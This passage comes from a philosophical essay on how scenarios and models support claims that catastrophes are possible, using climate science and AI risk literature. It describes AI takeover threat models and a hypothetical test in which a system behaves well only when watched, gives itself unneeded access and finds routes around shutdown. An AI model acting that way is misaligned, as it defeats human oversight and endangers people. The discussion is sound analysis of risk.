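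The philosopher Joel Katzav thinks Betz asks for too much in requiring scientists to show that a prediction is consistent with everything they know. They know, for example, that ice, ocean and atmosphere affect one another in ways that matter for sea level, but they lack the computing power to work out all the consequences. They can therefore check a prediction against only part of what they know. Under Betz's requirement, they could hardly tell governments anything about what is possible.

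Katzav also rejects the lenient view that something is possible whenever nobody knows it to be false. In *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science* (Katzav 2025), he describes a six-year-old who suspects that the neighbours' child has been hacking his offline Minecraft world at night, while the computer is off, and improving its graphics. Nothing the boy knows about hacking rules this out. But he knows so little that his suspicion gives him no information about what could happen, and he could come up with endless other suspicions just as good.

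On Katzav's own account, a claim is epistemically possible only if nobody knows it to be false and it fits what people know, at least roughly, about "the basic way things are" in the area concerned. This knowledge covers the circumstances and the laws or mechanisms at work. To establish a possibility, scientists have to show that something like the actual mechanisms could bring about the outcome in something like the actual circumstances.

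Katzav supports this account with a dispute about Antarctica. Floating ice shelves hold back parts of the ice sheet, and if they disappear, they may expose tall cliffs that collapse and uncover more cliffs behind them. In 2016 Robert DeConto and David Pollard used a model of this process to argue that Antarctica could raise sea level by more than a metre by 2100. Estimates that left out the process had reached only 0.45 metres. In 2019 Fiona Clerc and colleagues challenged the assumption that cliffs collapse once they are taller than about 90 metres. Using observations of an ice shelf that had broken up, they estimated that a shelf would take days or weeks to disappear. In their model, cliffs that lose support this slowly collapse only if they are taller than about 540 metres.

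In 2016, nobody knew that a sea-level rise of more than a metre from Antarctica was impossible. DeConto and Pollard still argued that it was possible, and Clerc and colleagues objected, with both sides treating the possibility as something that had yet to be established. If the rise counted as possible just because nobody knew it to be impossible, the argument would have been unnecessary and the objection irrelevant. Katzav concludes that the scientists were using a more demanding notion of possibility, like his own.

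He is probably right about how these scientists use the word, but this does not settle what policymakers should do. Katzav says that people should take established possibilities seriously in practice, and that it may be unclear whether they should do the same for outcomes that come close to this standard. A city building a sea wall to last a century may not want to wait until scientists agree about ice cliffs. It is also hard to say how good an approximation has to be, though Katzav's examples help a little. He thinks a model made of two equations is too crude to show when the next ice age could begin, but that coarse three-dimensional models of the climate system can be good enough.

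On his account, someone defending the AI scenario has to describe how something like actual AI systems could come to have the unintended goal and keep control of something like an actual grid. It isn't enough to point out that nobody has proved the scenario impossible.

### Whether climate models show only possibilities

Betz and Katzav both hold that scientists should usually treat the predictions of complex climate models as possibilities rather than attach probabilities to them. Katzav reports an objection from Frame and colleagues (2007) and Frigg and colleagues (2015) that anyone who holds this view must specify which predictions count as possibilities worth taking seriously. He answers that his definition and Betz's both do this.

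Dethier (2023), in *Against "Possibilist" Interpretations of Climate Models*, makes three further objections. One is that a model with false assumptions can still be a useful guide to the actual world. Astronomers can predict how planets move while treating them as points without size, and climate models from as early as the 1970s have predicted fairly well how temperature responds to greenhouse gases.

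Katzav replied in 2025 that he had never concluded that the models were unreliable merely because some of their assumptions are false. He accepts that the models have had successes, but thinks that scientists usually cannot tell what those successes imply about uncertain predictions. To find out how much a known error matters, they would have to rely on the very models they are trying to assess. For example, models from around 2010 could simulate a collapse this century of the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north, but only if about ten times as much fresh water entered the ocean as was thought, on the best estimates, to have caused past collapses. The same models reproduced twentieth-century warming well, but scientists could not tell from this how far to trust them about the currents.

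Dethier's second objection concerns past warming. To work out how much of the observed warming is due to greenhouse gases, scientists compare it with the pattern that each possible cause would produce, and they usually get these patterns from models. If models showed only what is possible, these studies would show only that humans had *possibly* warmed the planet. This is a strong objection to the claim that models never show more than possibilities, but it has less force against Katzav, whose claim is about predictions and has exceptions. As Dethier points out, though, scientists also use the results of such studies to forecast future warming, so it is hard to separate using models to explain the past from using them to predict the future.

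He also objects that people who report only possibilities have nothing to say about extreme outcomes. If each model independently has a 5 per cent chance of producing an extreme result, the chance that *n* models all miss it is 0.95^*n*, which first falls below one half when *n* is 14. With fewer than 14 models, scientists would more likely than not see no extreme result, and the groups of models that they studied for many years produced fewer extremes than this calculation suggests. Scientists who use a probability distribution can at least widen its tails to correct for such a bias.

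Katzav answers that scientists can use what they know about processes missing from the models, and that a low probability can hide an important difference. An enormous volcanic eruption by 2100 is improbable because people know that such eruptions happen but are rare. With the ice cliffs, nobody yet knows whether the process could have a large effect by then. If scientists give both a probability of 1 per cent, they hide this difference. Katzav would instead use degrees of possibility, where 1 means fully possible, 0 means impossible, and the numbers between are for outcomes that nobody has fully established. The degree to which at least one of two outcomes is possible is simply the larger of their two degrees:

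Π(*A* or *B*) = max(Π(*A*), Π(*B*)).

Degrees of possibility do not add up the way probabilities do. If one model establishes that an outcome is fully possible, nine more with the same result leave the degree at 1. Scientists therefore do not become more confident just because several models agree, which is an advantage when the models share an error. The drawback is that every established possibility gets the same number, however remote it is. Katzav admits that people informally rank some possibilities as more remote than others, and that the formal theory does not yet capture this. Planners choosing a sea wall for a city would probably want such a ranking.

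### Hansson on arguments from mere possibility

In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson 2005), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson defines a mere possibility argument as one that draws a conclusion from the mere possibility that an action will have certain consequences. His examples come from nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules. An opponent may argue that nobody should develop nanotechnology because it can lead to new means of mind control, which nobody should bring about. An enthusiast may argue just as easily that people must develop it because it can lead to tiny devices that clear blocked arteries.

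Such arguments are sometimes good. If a visitor to an arms factory is about to fire a newly made pistol at his own head for fun, it makes sense to warn him that it could be loaded, even if there is no reason to think it is, because he loses nothing worth having by putting it down.

People can produce an unlimited number of these arguments. Because actions have complex effects, almost any action could cause a social conflict that ends in war, and so could doing nothing. Hansson thinks people should usually ignore a danger of this sort unless they have a reason to link it more closely to one option than to the others. He also warns against considering only the possibilities that someone happens to mention, or only those that support what one already believes. He proposes two tests to counter these habits.

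To apply the test of alternative effects, people look for an opposite effect of the same action. Some critics fear that nanotechnology will produce insect-sized flying robots that armies could use to attack. Hansson replies that such robots could equally gather intelligence, and that states with reliable intelligence about one another may be less likely to go to war. The critic can answer that terrorists could use the robots too, and a defender can say that the robots would make it harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson does not try to settle this dispute. The original argument fails if the opposite effect is at least as plausible as the feared one and matters at least as much. If the two effects matter equally, this only cancels the argument against the technology and does not show that anyone should develop it.

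The test of alternative causes is whether the outcome is just as plausible without the action. Critics also warn of a "nano divide" between people who have access to nanotechnology and people who do not. Hansson points out that almost any useful new technology could have this effect, including those that would receive nanotechnology's funding instead. Similarly, if engineers could make drones as small as the robots by ordinary methods, giving up nanotechnology would not prevent the attacks. The test also applies to hoped-for benefits. Nanotechnology might provide cheap drinking water from the sea, but until someone can outline how, it is just as plausible that biotechnology would do so.

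In the AI scenario, a critic could point out that human hackers have already caused blackouts. This weakens the argument for avoiding AI because it could cause a blackout, but it does not address the fear of a system that nobody can stop, unless hackers could plausibly achieve that too.

Both tests depend on judging which outcomes are more plausible. Hansson counts an opposite effect as "not less plausible" if people cannot tell which of the two is more plausible. When they know almost nothing, this is true of nearly any pair, so an inventive person could cancel almost any warning by imagining a large enough benefit. People therefore need to learn what they can about the outcomes before they apply the tests. Hansson later included this in a procedure with five steps:

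1. Look for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions.
2. Have scientists evaluate them, which may make some more specific and refute others.
3. Apply the two symmetry tests to those that remain.
4. Judge how serious each one is by asking whether the effect would be new, whether it would have no limits in space or time, and whether it would disturb a complex system.
5. Imagine looking back on the decision later, and look for a course of action that people could still defend.

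Suppose someone wants to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a particular organ, because the devices may prove toxic after many years. The devices may also cure diseases better than existing treatments do. Toxicologists can test the materials, and if they find nothing that favours one possibility over the other, the possible benefit may cancel the warning. The danger would be less serious if doctors could stop using the devices than if the devices could copy themselves and spread. Finally, the researchers can imagine that patients fall ill in twenty years' time, and ask whether they could still defend having gone ahead after careful trials. This procedure does not produce a number, and two careful people could follow it and disagree, but they would at least have considered the same possibilities.

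### Giving outcomes probabilities

Many risk analysts think that this is not enough and that outcomes need probabilities. Betz quotes the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley (2004), who say that probability is in principle "uniquely appropriate for the representation and quantification of all forms of uncertainty". He names Stephen Schneider (2001) as a prominent defender of this view in climate policy.

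Officials have a good practical reason to state how likely they think an imagined outcome is. A city that builds a wall against a one-metre rise in sea level, when it could have paid more for protection against two metres, is acting as if the larger rise is too unlikely to be worth the money. If officials state the probability they have in mind, other people can criticise it.

Betz objects that the numbers often have no sound basis. Some analysts count how many models or scenarios agree and treat the proportion as a probability, although nobody chose them as a random sample of what could happen. Others ask experts, who may have no relevant experience. One study of the Atlantic currents found that the experts' degrees of confidence were not even consistent with one another. These failures count against precise figures, but someone could still defend a wide range of probabilities. Betz suspects,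 however, that for the climate a justified range would often run from 0 to 1, and so would add nothing to the claim that the outcome is possible.

### When the list of outcomes is incomplete

Nobody can give a probability to an outcome that nobody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) regard this as the main obstacle to estimating catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI systems. When regulators assess a new medicine, they already know what liver damage is and mainly need to find out how often the medicine causes it. With AI, people lack a full list of the harms to look for, and they tend to expect only the kinds of disaster that have happened before.

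Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have occurred, those that people have imagined but not observed, and those that nobody has imagined. They propose that teams of writers regularly produce detailed scenarios, so that fewer catastrophes remain unimagined. Insurance underwriters, working independently of the writers, would then estimate how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do. The writers and underwriters would repeat this many times, and decision-makers would use the combined results.

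Their starting point is a standard insurance model, in which the total loss by time *t* is

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_*N*(*t*),

where *N*(*t*) is the number of catastrophes so far and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. If a certain kind of catastrophe happened once every fifty years on average and cost 100 billion dollars each time, the expected loss would be 2 billion dollars a year. An analyst who relied only on past events would put it at zero until the first one happened. Once someone has described the catastrophe, underwriters can at least try to estimate both figures.

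The proposal has a precedent in terrorism insurance. For a 2024 exercise, US officials asked insurers to assume that a car bomb had spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. The officials specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind, and asked the insurers to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

The precedent supports only half of the proposal, because the insurers had to estimate the damage from an attack that the officials had stipulated. The quoted instructions did not include estimating its probability. The insurers could also draw on what they knew about the buildings and businesses in the area. Underwriters assessing an AI catastrophe would have to estimate its probability too, and Betz's doubts about experts without relevant experience would apply to them.

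Carpenter and colleagues argue that, under reasonable assumptions, their method gives better estimates than relying on past events alone. That is plausible, but improving on past events alone is a low standard for catastrophes that have never happened. They do not claim that the method removes the deeper uncertainty. However many scenarios the scenario writers produce, they cannot tell from their list how many catastrophes it omits or whether it omits the most likely one.

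## How arguments about AI catastrophe use imagined scenarios

Carpenter and colleagues propose having one group write scenarios and another judge how likely they are. Most people who write about AI catastrophe do both, and readers often cannot tell what a scenario is for. An author may offer it as her reason for thinking that a catastrophe is possible. She may already have a general argument and use the scenario to illustrate it. Or she may be predicting that events will go roughly as she describes.

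A reader can find out which by supposing that part of the story is impossible, such as the virus spreading through the air, and asking what the author would then have to retract.

| What the author uses the scenario for | What she claims | What she loses if the story proves impossible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supporting a possibility claim | A catastrophe could happen, because it could happen like this | Her reason for the claim, unless she has another story |
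| Illustrating a general argument | A catastrophe could happen for general reasons, and this is one way | An example |
| Forecasting | Events will probably go roughly like this | The forecast, although a catastrophe might still come about in another way |

A person might think AI could destroy humanity only because she has read a story about a system that seizes a power grid. She is using the story to support a possibility claim. If she learns that operators could defeat the system with manual switches, she has no reason left for her belief.

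*Scenarios and supporting arguments*, a page by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, lists disaster scenarios and gives the arguments for each one separately. In the most discussed scenario, AI systems with their own goals outperform people at strategy, take control, and bring about a future that people do not want. AI Impacts finds the main argument for this scenario suggestive but not watertight. The group lists a shortage of concrete scenarios that seem plausible and realistic as a general counterargument. This shortage is a serious problem for anyone who uses scenarios to support a possibility claim, but it matters less for someone with a general argument if people can foresee an outcome without foreseeing how it will come about.

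### Foreseeing the outcome but not the path

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers cannot choose exactly what AI systems will end up wanting, because they train the systems rather than write them line by line. They argue that a system far more intelligent than people would probably want things that leave no room for humans, and that it would win the resulting conflict. The book includes a story in which one such system wipes out humanity, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect events to follow it.

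Some people who warn of AI catastrophe compare the situation to playing chess against a master. An amateur playing Magnus Carlsen can be almost certain that he will lose, but he cannot say how, because to predict Carlsen's moves he would have to be about as good as Carlsen. By this analogy, a sceptic who demands to know exactly how an AI system would defeat humanity is asking for something that nobody could give her even if the danger were real.

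This is a good answer to that demand, because people often know how something will end without knowing the steps. For example, someone who bets on roulette every day for a year will almost certainly lose money, though nobody can predict which spins will lose.

However, the amateur has a lot of evidence that he will lose. Carlsen has beaten many weaker players under the same rules and with the same starting pieces. The pieces matter because a player with only a king cannot give checkmate, however skilful he is. To apply the analogy to AI, we would need to know that the system has the resources to win, or could get them. In the power grid scenario, the system would need a way to operate the switches in a substation as well as a talent for planning.

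Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a clever system would acquire what it lacks by persuading people, paying them or breaking into other computers. That may be true, and a system with internet access starts with more than a chess player who has only a king. But this is a claim about actual computers and people, so it needs support beyond the chess analogy. The analogy also assumes that an opponent could be as far above people as Carlsen is above an amateur.

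AI Impacts has also set out ten general arguments for existential risk from AI as lists of premises, without any detailed story. One argument is that humans dominate other animals because they are better at thinking and coordinating, so AI systems that are better still would dominate humans. Because this argument rests on a precedent, people can dispute it without imagining a scenario. One objection is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them. Another is that humans may owe their position less to individual intelligence than to their ability to share and store what they learn. This second objection offers limited reassurance, since computers are also good at sharing and storing information.

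Someone who reasonably accepts the premises of such an argument has a reason to think a catastrophe is possible, even if she cannot describe one. People who accepted Tsiolkovsky's rocket formula before anyone had built a rocket that could reach orbit were in a similar position. But the formula followed from a well-tested theory, and nobody has a comparable theory of how intelligence leads to power.

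### *AI 2027* as a forecast

In *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how AI development would unfold. Their scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses AI systems to speed up its own research and finds that one of them has goals it did not intend. The story has two endings. Humanity survives in the ending where OpenBrain slows down. In the other, the company keeps racing a Chinese rival, and in mid-2030 the AI releases biological weapons in major cities, which infect almost everyone unnoticed. The AI then triggers them with a chemical spray, and drones kill most of the survivors.

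The team concedes that nobody can predict such events accurately, and compares the task to predicting how a third world war would go. They think trying is still useful, just as it is useful for armed forces to play out wars that may never happen.

A well-supported forecast of a catastrophe would also justify the claim that one is possible. But a forecast is harder to support, because it requires showing that events are likely to take this path, not just that they could.

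*AI 2027* has the advantage of dating its early stages, so readers can compare them with what happens. If AI research speeds up as the scenario describes, that will support its assumptions about the pace of progress, but it will give much less support to the ending. Similarly, an analyst who correctly predicts how many warships a country will build has not shown that the fleet would win a war.

Different parts of a scenario can serve different purposes. Kokotajlo and his colleagues offer the account of AI research as a forecast, but the biological weapons and drones work better as an illustration of what a hostile and very capable system might do. A biologist who proved that no spray could trigger such an infection would refute the last step of one ending, but not the rest of the forecast.

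### Stories in which humanity survives

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the task round and ask how humanity could survive. They start with an argument that has two premises. AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. For humanity to survive, at least one premise has to be false, and they describe four ways this could happen:

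- Technical plateau: the science proves too difficult, and AI systems never become extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make them so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Each story faces its own challenge. Researchers have a great deal of money and talent and have made rapid progress, which counts against a technical plateau. A lasting ban would need every country to agree, although each would gain from breaking it. AI systems may come into conflict with people over scarce resources, or because people plan to control them. And the more powerful the systems become, the more reliable oversight has to be.

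Cappelen and colleagues think this puts the burden of proof on the sceptic. She can no longer dismiss stories of destruction as speculative, because her own story of survival may be just as speculative. This is fair to a sceptic who is confident that humanity will survive, but less fair to someone like van Inwagen, who would say only that he cannot judge matters so far from experience. Since he makes no prediction, he does not have to explain how humanity would survive.

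The stories also provide a way to estimate the probability of destruction. Humanity survives if any one of the four layers of protection holds, so it is destroyed only if all four fail:

P(destruction) = (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × (1 − *p*₃) × (1 − *p*₄),

where each *p* is the chance that a layer holds, given that the layers before it have failed. If every *p* is 50 per cent, the probability of destruction is about 6 per cent. If every *p* is 70 per cent, it is 0.8 per cent, and at 90 per cent it is 0.01 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues argue that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident in her survival stories to rule out any significant risk. Whether 70 per cent is confident enough depends on whether she regards a 0.8 per cent chance of destruction as significant.

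The condition that the earlier layers have failed matters because a system that has hidden its goals from the people who tried to align it may well be able to hide them from the people who oversee it too, so oversight may be least reliable when people most need it.

The philosopher Leonard Dung objects that there may be other ways to survive. For instance, if there are many superintelligent systems, those that share human values might restrain the others. If the list of ways to survive is incomplete, the calculation gives only an upper bound on the risk. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this in principle but doubt that the error is large. They compare the calculation to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons she might stay away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. They think it would be odd if she stayed away for any other reason.

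The comparison is not very reassuring, because people know why guests miss parties from having seen it happen many times, and nobody has seen a civilisation survive or fail to survive superintelligent machines. Van Fraassen's worry about a bad lot applies here too, to lists of futures instead of explanations.

The method also does little to show that a catastrophe is possible. Cappelen and colleagues define "extremely powerful" systems as those with the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival. Anyone who doubts that a machine could have such capabilities will therefore expect a technical plateau, which is the first survival story, so the whole dispute about possibility takes place within that story. To support their view of that story, they point out that AI systems might improve themselves at an accelerating rate, and that millions of systems only as intelligent as people could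 be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and the weapons. They say in a footnote that they will not weigh up the ways the destruction could happen, such as military weapons, an engineered virus or a gradual loss of economic power.

### Critics who say that conceivable is not enough

Dubber and Lazar (2025) complain that AI safety researchers mostly describe loss of control over AI vaguely and without relying on evidence. In their view, such work shows that catastrophic outcomes are conceivable but gives no guidance about what to do. They add that it may encourage delay, because a reader could conclude that, unless AI takes off suddenly, there will be time to wait for clearer signs of danger.

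In effect, they say that these researchers have supported a weak possibility claim when governments need a practical one. The criticism applies to anyone who offers only a coherent story about a power grid. It applies less well to Cappelen and colleagues, who draw different advice from each survival story. For example, they advise people who hope for a ban to be ready to use AI accidents to win support for one, and people who rely on oversight to work on monitoring. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the suggestion that it is safe to wait, because they think humanity would not get a second attempt.

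Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large databases of journal articles in September 2024 and found 233 entries on existential risk and AI. After removing duplicates and papers that did not fit their criteria, they had 81. They report that these papers contain many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of when a catastrophic tipping point will arrive. They also found little discussion of infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies.

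Many of the papers link the loss of control to consciousness or other inner states. One predicts that AI systems will develop motivations as they become aware of their own mortality. Bareis and colleagues also cite the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's warning about "if and then" reasoning. An author writing a scenario can suppose that a certain machine exists, discuss what people must do about it, and end up treating the supposition as a forecast.

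Still, the review shows more about the quality of this literature than about the risk, because finding many bad arguments for a conclusion does not refute a good one. The premises that AI Impacts lists for its argument about competent AI agents do not mention consciousness or mortality, so a defender of that argument could agree with much of the criticism. The review's search also covered only journal articles and predated *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The review's most useful suggestion is to look at what a scenario leaves out. For the power grid scenario, this means asking who gave the AI system access, who could withdraw it, and what the company and its regulator would be doing in the meantime.

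Grba (2025) is harsher in *Insidious Imaginaries*, tracing much speculation about AI to science fiction, quasi-religious hopes and the interests of technology companies. Even if he is right about these origins, that doesn't show that the speculation is false.

Grba also objects to the arguments themselves. He says that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes how a superintelligent program might take over the world but does not explain how it would come to exist. According to Grba, Bostrom treats the possibility of such a program as "obviously plausible". If Grba is right, this is a serious gap, because the takeover story assumes that the program exists and so cannot support the claim that one is possible.

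Grba further argues that superintelligence would be a unique event, so nobody can check predictions about it against precedents. This makes precise forecasts doubtful, but it counts equally against a confident prediction that nothing will go wrong. He also objects that a program built for a fixed purpose would have no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose. This objection is weaker, because the people he criticises usually say that the program would seek power as a means to whatever purpose it has, much as a chess program captures pieces in order to win.

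### Why an informative model may be too complex to study

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) explain why formal models, of the kind climate scientists use, may not be able to replace stories that are too loose. They consider the hypothesis that virtually any goal, if a system pursued it to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true, but ask what a model would have to contain to help anyone decide.

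Their starting point is an argument with four steps:

1. People cannot fully specify what they value, because notions like happiness are hard to define formally.
2. A system with a wrongly specified goal has an incentive to disrupt its surroundings, since it can use almost anything as a resource.
3. People depend on those surroundings, so extreme disruption would kill them.
4. Restrictions will not hold a sufficiently powerful system.

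To illustrate the last step, they imagine a robot whose owners have told it to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot might persuade someone outside the circle to carry out its plans, build a second robot that the rule does not cover, or damage its own cameras so that it cannot see the chalk. It might also do something that nobody foresaw.

Kovarik and colleagues explain their method with a simpler dispute. Alice has pointed a rocket at the Moon, and Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket gets there. A model in which the Moon stands still cannot show whether Bob is right, however precise it is otherwise. A model can be inaccurate and still be useful, but it has to include what the argument is about.

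Each step of the argument about AI imposes a condition of this kind. The first step requires a model that doesn't include harm as a basic ingredient. If the system chooses between an action called "help" and one called "harm", the label replaces what the model should explain. Kung makes a similar complaint about labels in imagined scenes. The second step requires a world that the system can take apart almost completely. Most computer games don't meet this condition because their scenery can't be altered. The third step requires an outcome that represents human extinction, which a crash in a boat-racing game does not.

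For the fourth, the model needs at least one way around the restrictions. For example, it could contain other agents who respond flexibly to what the system does, or let the system copy itself. Finally, to prove anything rigorously, experts would have to find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal they were studying and show that it was nearly optimal. They can do this for some variants of poker, but not for the real world.

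Each condition makes the model more complicated, and a model that meets them all may be too complicated to solve. Researchers could run experiments instead, but these might require building increasingly powerful AI, which is what worries them. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the danger, if it exists, might be undetectable with current scientific methods.

They say only that this might be so, and they allow that people could study parts of the problem separately with simpler models. If they are right, neither critics nor those who fear the catastrophe can cite the lack of a rigorous model as evidence, because the model would be missing whether or not the catastrophe is possible. In Betz's terms, the outcome would remain merely articulated. Even a proof of the hypothesis would leave the practical question open, because the hypothesis concerns unlimited pursuit of a goal, which may be beyond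 any machine.

### Where optimists and pessimists part ways

Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to find the source of the dispute between AI optimists and pessimists. They used language models to split what guests on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* had said about AI into separate premises, compare each optimist's reasoning with each pessimist's, and look for the disagreements that gave rise to the others.

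In the 2026 revision of the study, which covers 7,477 such pairs on existential risk, 40 per cent of these root disagreements are about what causes what, 26 per cent about forecasts, 19 per cent about present facts, and 11 per cent about values. But 39 per cent of the premises the guests state are factual, so the two sides seem to agree about many facts and draw different conclusions from them. Truong and colleagues summarise the dispute as one between design and emergence, in which optimists see AI as a product whose behaviour its makers can anticipate and pessimists see it as a process that can exceed human foresight.

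The AI researcher Yann LeCun expects people to manage the risks of AI through gradual development and countermeasures. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replies that an existential catastrophe allows no second chance. They disagree about whether past success with countermeasures shows anything about a risk from which nobody can recover, which is close to a dispute about what counts as evidence. Truong and colleagues have no separate category for disagreements about evidence and class this one as factual.

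The percentages deserve some caution because the finding for the same two men changed between versions of the study. An earlier version, which looked for a single root of disagreement in each pair, found that they differed over whether anyone can control advanced AI. The revision finds three roots, each of a different type. The general result is still believable, and it suggests that imagining more scenarios will not settle the disagreement. An optimist can imagine AI that improves slowly while engineers correct its faults, and a pessimist can imagine AI that surprises them. Both stories are coherent, but the two people disagree about which is closer to how AI systems actually work.

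### A system that behaves well only when someone is watching

Some of these questions concern what goes on inside an AI system, which nobody can observe directly. Traynor's method, which infers that the best explanation of an imagined event is itself possible, might seem suitable for them. The following analysis does not come from Traynor or any of the other works named above.

Imagine that a company tests an AI system on 500 tasks, running each task twice. In one run, the system sees a notice that engineers are recording what it does. In the other, there is no notice, but the engineers still record it. The system follows its instructions in every run with the notice, but in 200 of the 500 runs without it, the system also gives itself access to computers it does not need.

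It would be natural to say that the system behaves well only when it *believes* that someone is watching. But Traynor allows only observable facts as evidence, so the description should mention only notices and actions. There are at least four possible explanations:

- The system has a hidden goal. It behaves well under observation because the engineers would otherwise stop it.
- It has a habit. Its trainers penalised bad behaviour only when such a notice was present, so it learned to respond to the notice, as a dog may learn to stay off the sofa when its owner is in the room.
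- It is imitating stories. Its training text contained many tales of machines that misbehave in secret, and it continues the pattern.
- The notice happens to repeat part of the instructions, so the system makes fewer mistakes when it is there.

On these facts, the hidden goal is not clearly the best explanation. Suppose the engineers then replace the notice with a picture of a camera, which repeats no instructions and never appeared in training, and the system still behaves well. Without the picture, it takes different steps in different tasks, but each step would help it keep running after a planned shutdown. When the engineers block one route, it finds another. A single goal would explain all of this, while an explanation based on habit would need a separate habit for each case. The hidden goal now looks like the best explanation, much as a total freeze was the simplest explanation of the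 records in Shoemaker's universe.

If so, the method gives some support to the claim that an AI system could have a hidden goal. The support is only moderate because the additional facts are invented, and because a system trained on enough stories might also imitate a resourceful villain. Still, a sceptic has little reason to deny that the imagined tests could turn out this way. Cappelen and colleagues mention an experiment in which a model behaved differently when it thought it was outside the test environment, so real tests could also produce such a result.

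However, the inference does not support the claim that the system could cause a catastrophe. A hidden goal is a candidate because it would explain what the engineers saw. A takeover of the power grid next year would not explain why the system behaved well in yesterday's tests. It would be a further event, which people could observe if it happened. Adding that the system will one day black out the country does not make the hidden-goal explanation any better at explaining the test results.

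A defender of the scenario might instead start from the catastrophe, and suppose that the cities are dark and every attempt to stop the system has failed. A hidden goal may well be the best explanation of *these* events. But they include the catastrophe itself, so a sceptic can deny that things would happen that way, as Berkeley and Mach did with Newton's spheres.

The defender could point out that people never observe that *nobody can* stop a system, only that attempts to stop it fail, so perhaps the hidden fact that the system is unstoppable explains the failures. Suppose that operators try fifty different methods, including switching equipment by hand, and none works. They could then reasonably conclude that they cannot stop the system with the means they have. But a sceptic who expects the manual switches to work will not grant the fifty failures, and granting them would already concede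 most of what was in dispute.

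## Whether more detail makes a scenario better evidence

If a sceptic does not accept that the manual switches would fail, a defender of the AI scenario may describe the failure in more detail. She can name the substation, explain which equipment the system has disabled, and add personal details about the engineer who drives out to it. Sceptics often seem to be asking for this. Van Inwagen wants a great deal of detail before he will grant that transparent iron is possible, and Dubber and Lazar complain that accounts of AI escaping human control are vague. But psychologists have found that details can make a story more convincing than it should be, since people may find a detailed story more believable even though each added detail is another thing that could be false.

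### The conjunction rule

The psychologists' point depends on a simple law of probability, the conjunction rule. Two things cannot be more probable together than either of them is alone:

P(*A* and *B*) ≤ P(*B*).

Every day that is both windy and rainy is a rainy day, so windy and rainy days cannot outnumber rainy ones. Likewise, *A* and *B* together cannot be more probable than *B* alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) note in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that this rule holds whether or not *A* and *B* are independent.

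A scenario is a conjunction of all its steps, so its probability is the chance of the first step multiplied by the chance of the second given the first, and so on. If each of five steps is 80 per cent likely given the ones before, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent. With ten such steps it is about 11 per cent.

| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | Five steps | Ten steps |
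| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |

A critic who forgets the words "given the earlier ones" can get too low a figure from this calculation, because one step can make the next more likely, as with an AI system that has already hidden its goal once. Having many steps also doesn't by itself make a scenario unlikely. A walk to the shops can be divided into fifty steps, but it is still likely to succeed because nearly all of them are almost certain.

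### Why a possibility claim may still need detail

Suppose someone doubts that she can get from London to Rome in two days without flying. A friend writes out an itinerary with three trains. Hardly any traveller to Rome will take exactly those three, so the itinerary describes a very improbable journey. But the doubter can look up each train in a timetable, and if they all run and she has time to change between them, she knows that the trip is possible. If the friend had said only that there must be a way, that claim would have been more likely to be true than any particular itinerary, but she couldn't have checked it in a timetable.

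Van Inwagen's demand for detail is therefore compatible with the conjunction rule. He wants to know whether something is possible, and one improbable story can show that if its parts withstand scrutiny. Tversky and Kahneman accept this use of scenarios, saying that they can help "to establish the feasibility of outcomes", but object to relying mainly on them to judge how probable an outcome is.

It would be unfair for a sceptic to demand a specific story as proof that a catastrophe is possible, and then to dismiss the catastrophe because that story is unlikely.

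### Experiments on detailed stories

Most people know the conjunction rule in some form, but they often fail to apply it. Tversky and Kahneman described a fictional woman called Linda to 142 students. She is 31, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination. The students had to say which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable, because it includes the first, yet 85 per cent of the students chose it. Training helped somewhat. When people rated the probability of each statement instead, 82 per cent of 119 undergraduates made the mistake, compared with 36 per cent of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses.

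Linda's description is a character sketch, whereas a scenario usually links events as causes and effects. Such links also mislead people. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58 per cent wrongly thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. Age makes heart attacks more common, so the two facts seem to belong together. When the question instead paired the first man's heart attack with the age of a second, unrelated man, only 29 per cent of another 90 students made the mistake.

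Two further studies used forecasts. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students to estimate the probability of various events in the following year. One group considered a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other considered an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The average estimates were 2.2 per cent for the flood and 3.1 per cent for the earthquake and flood together.

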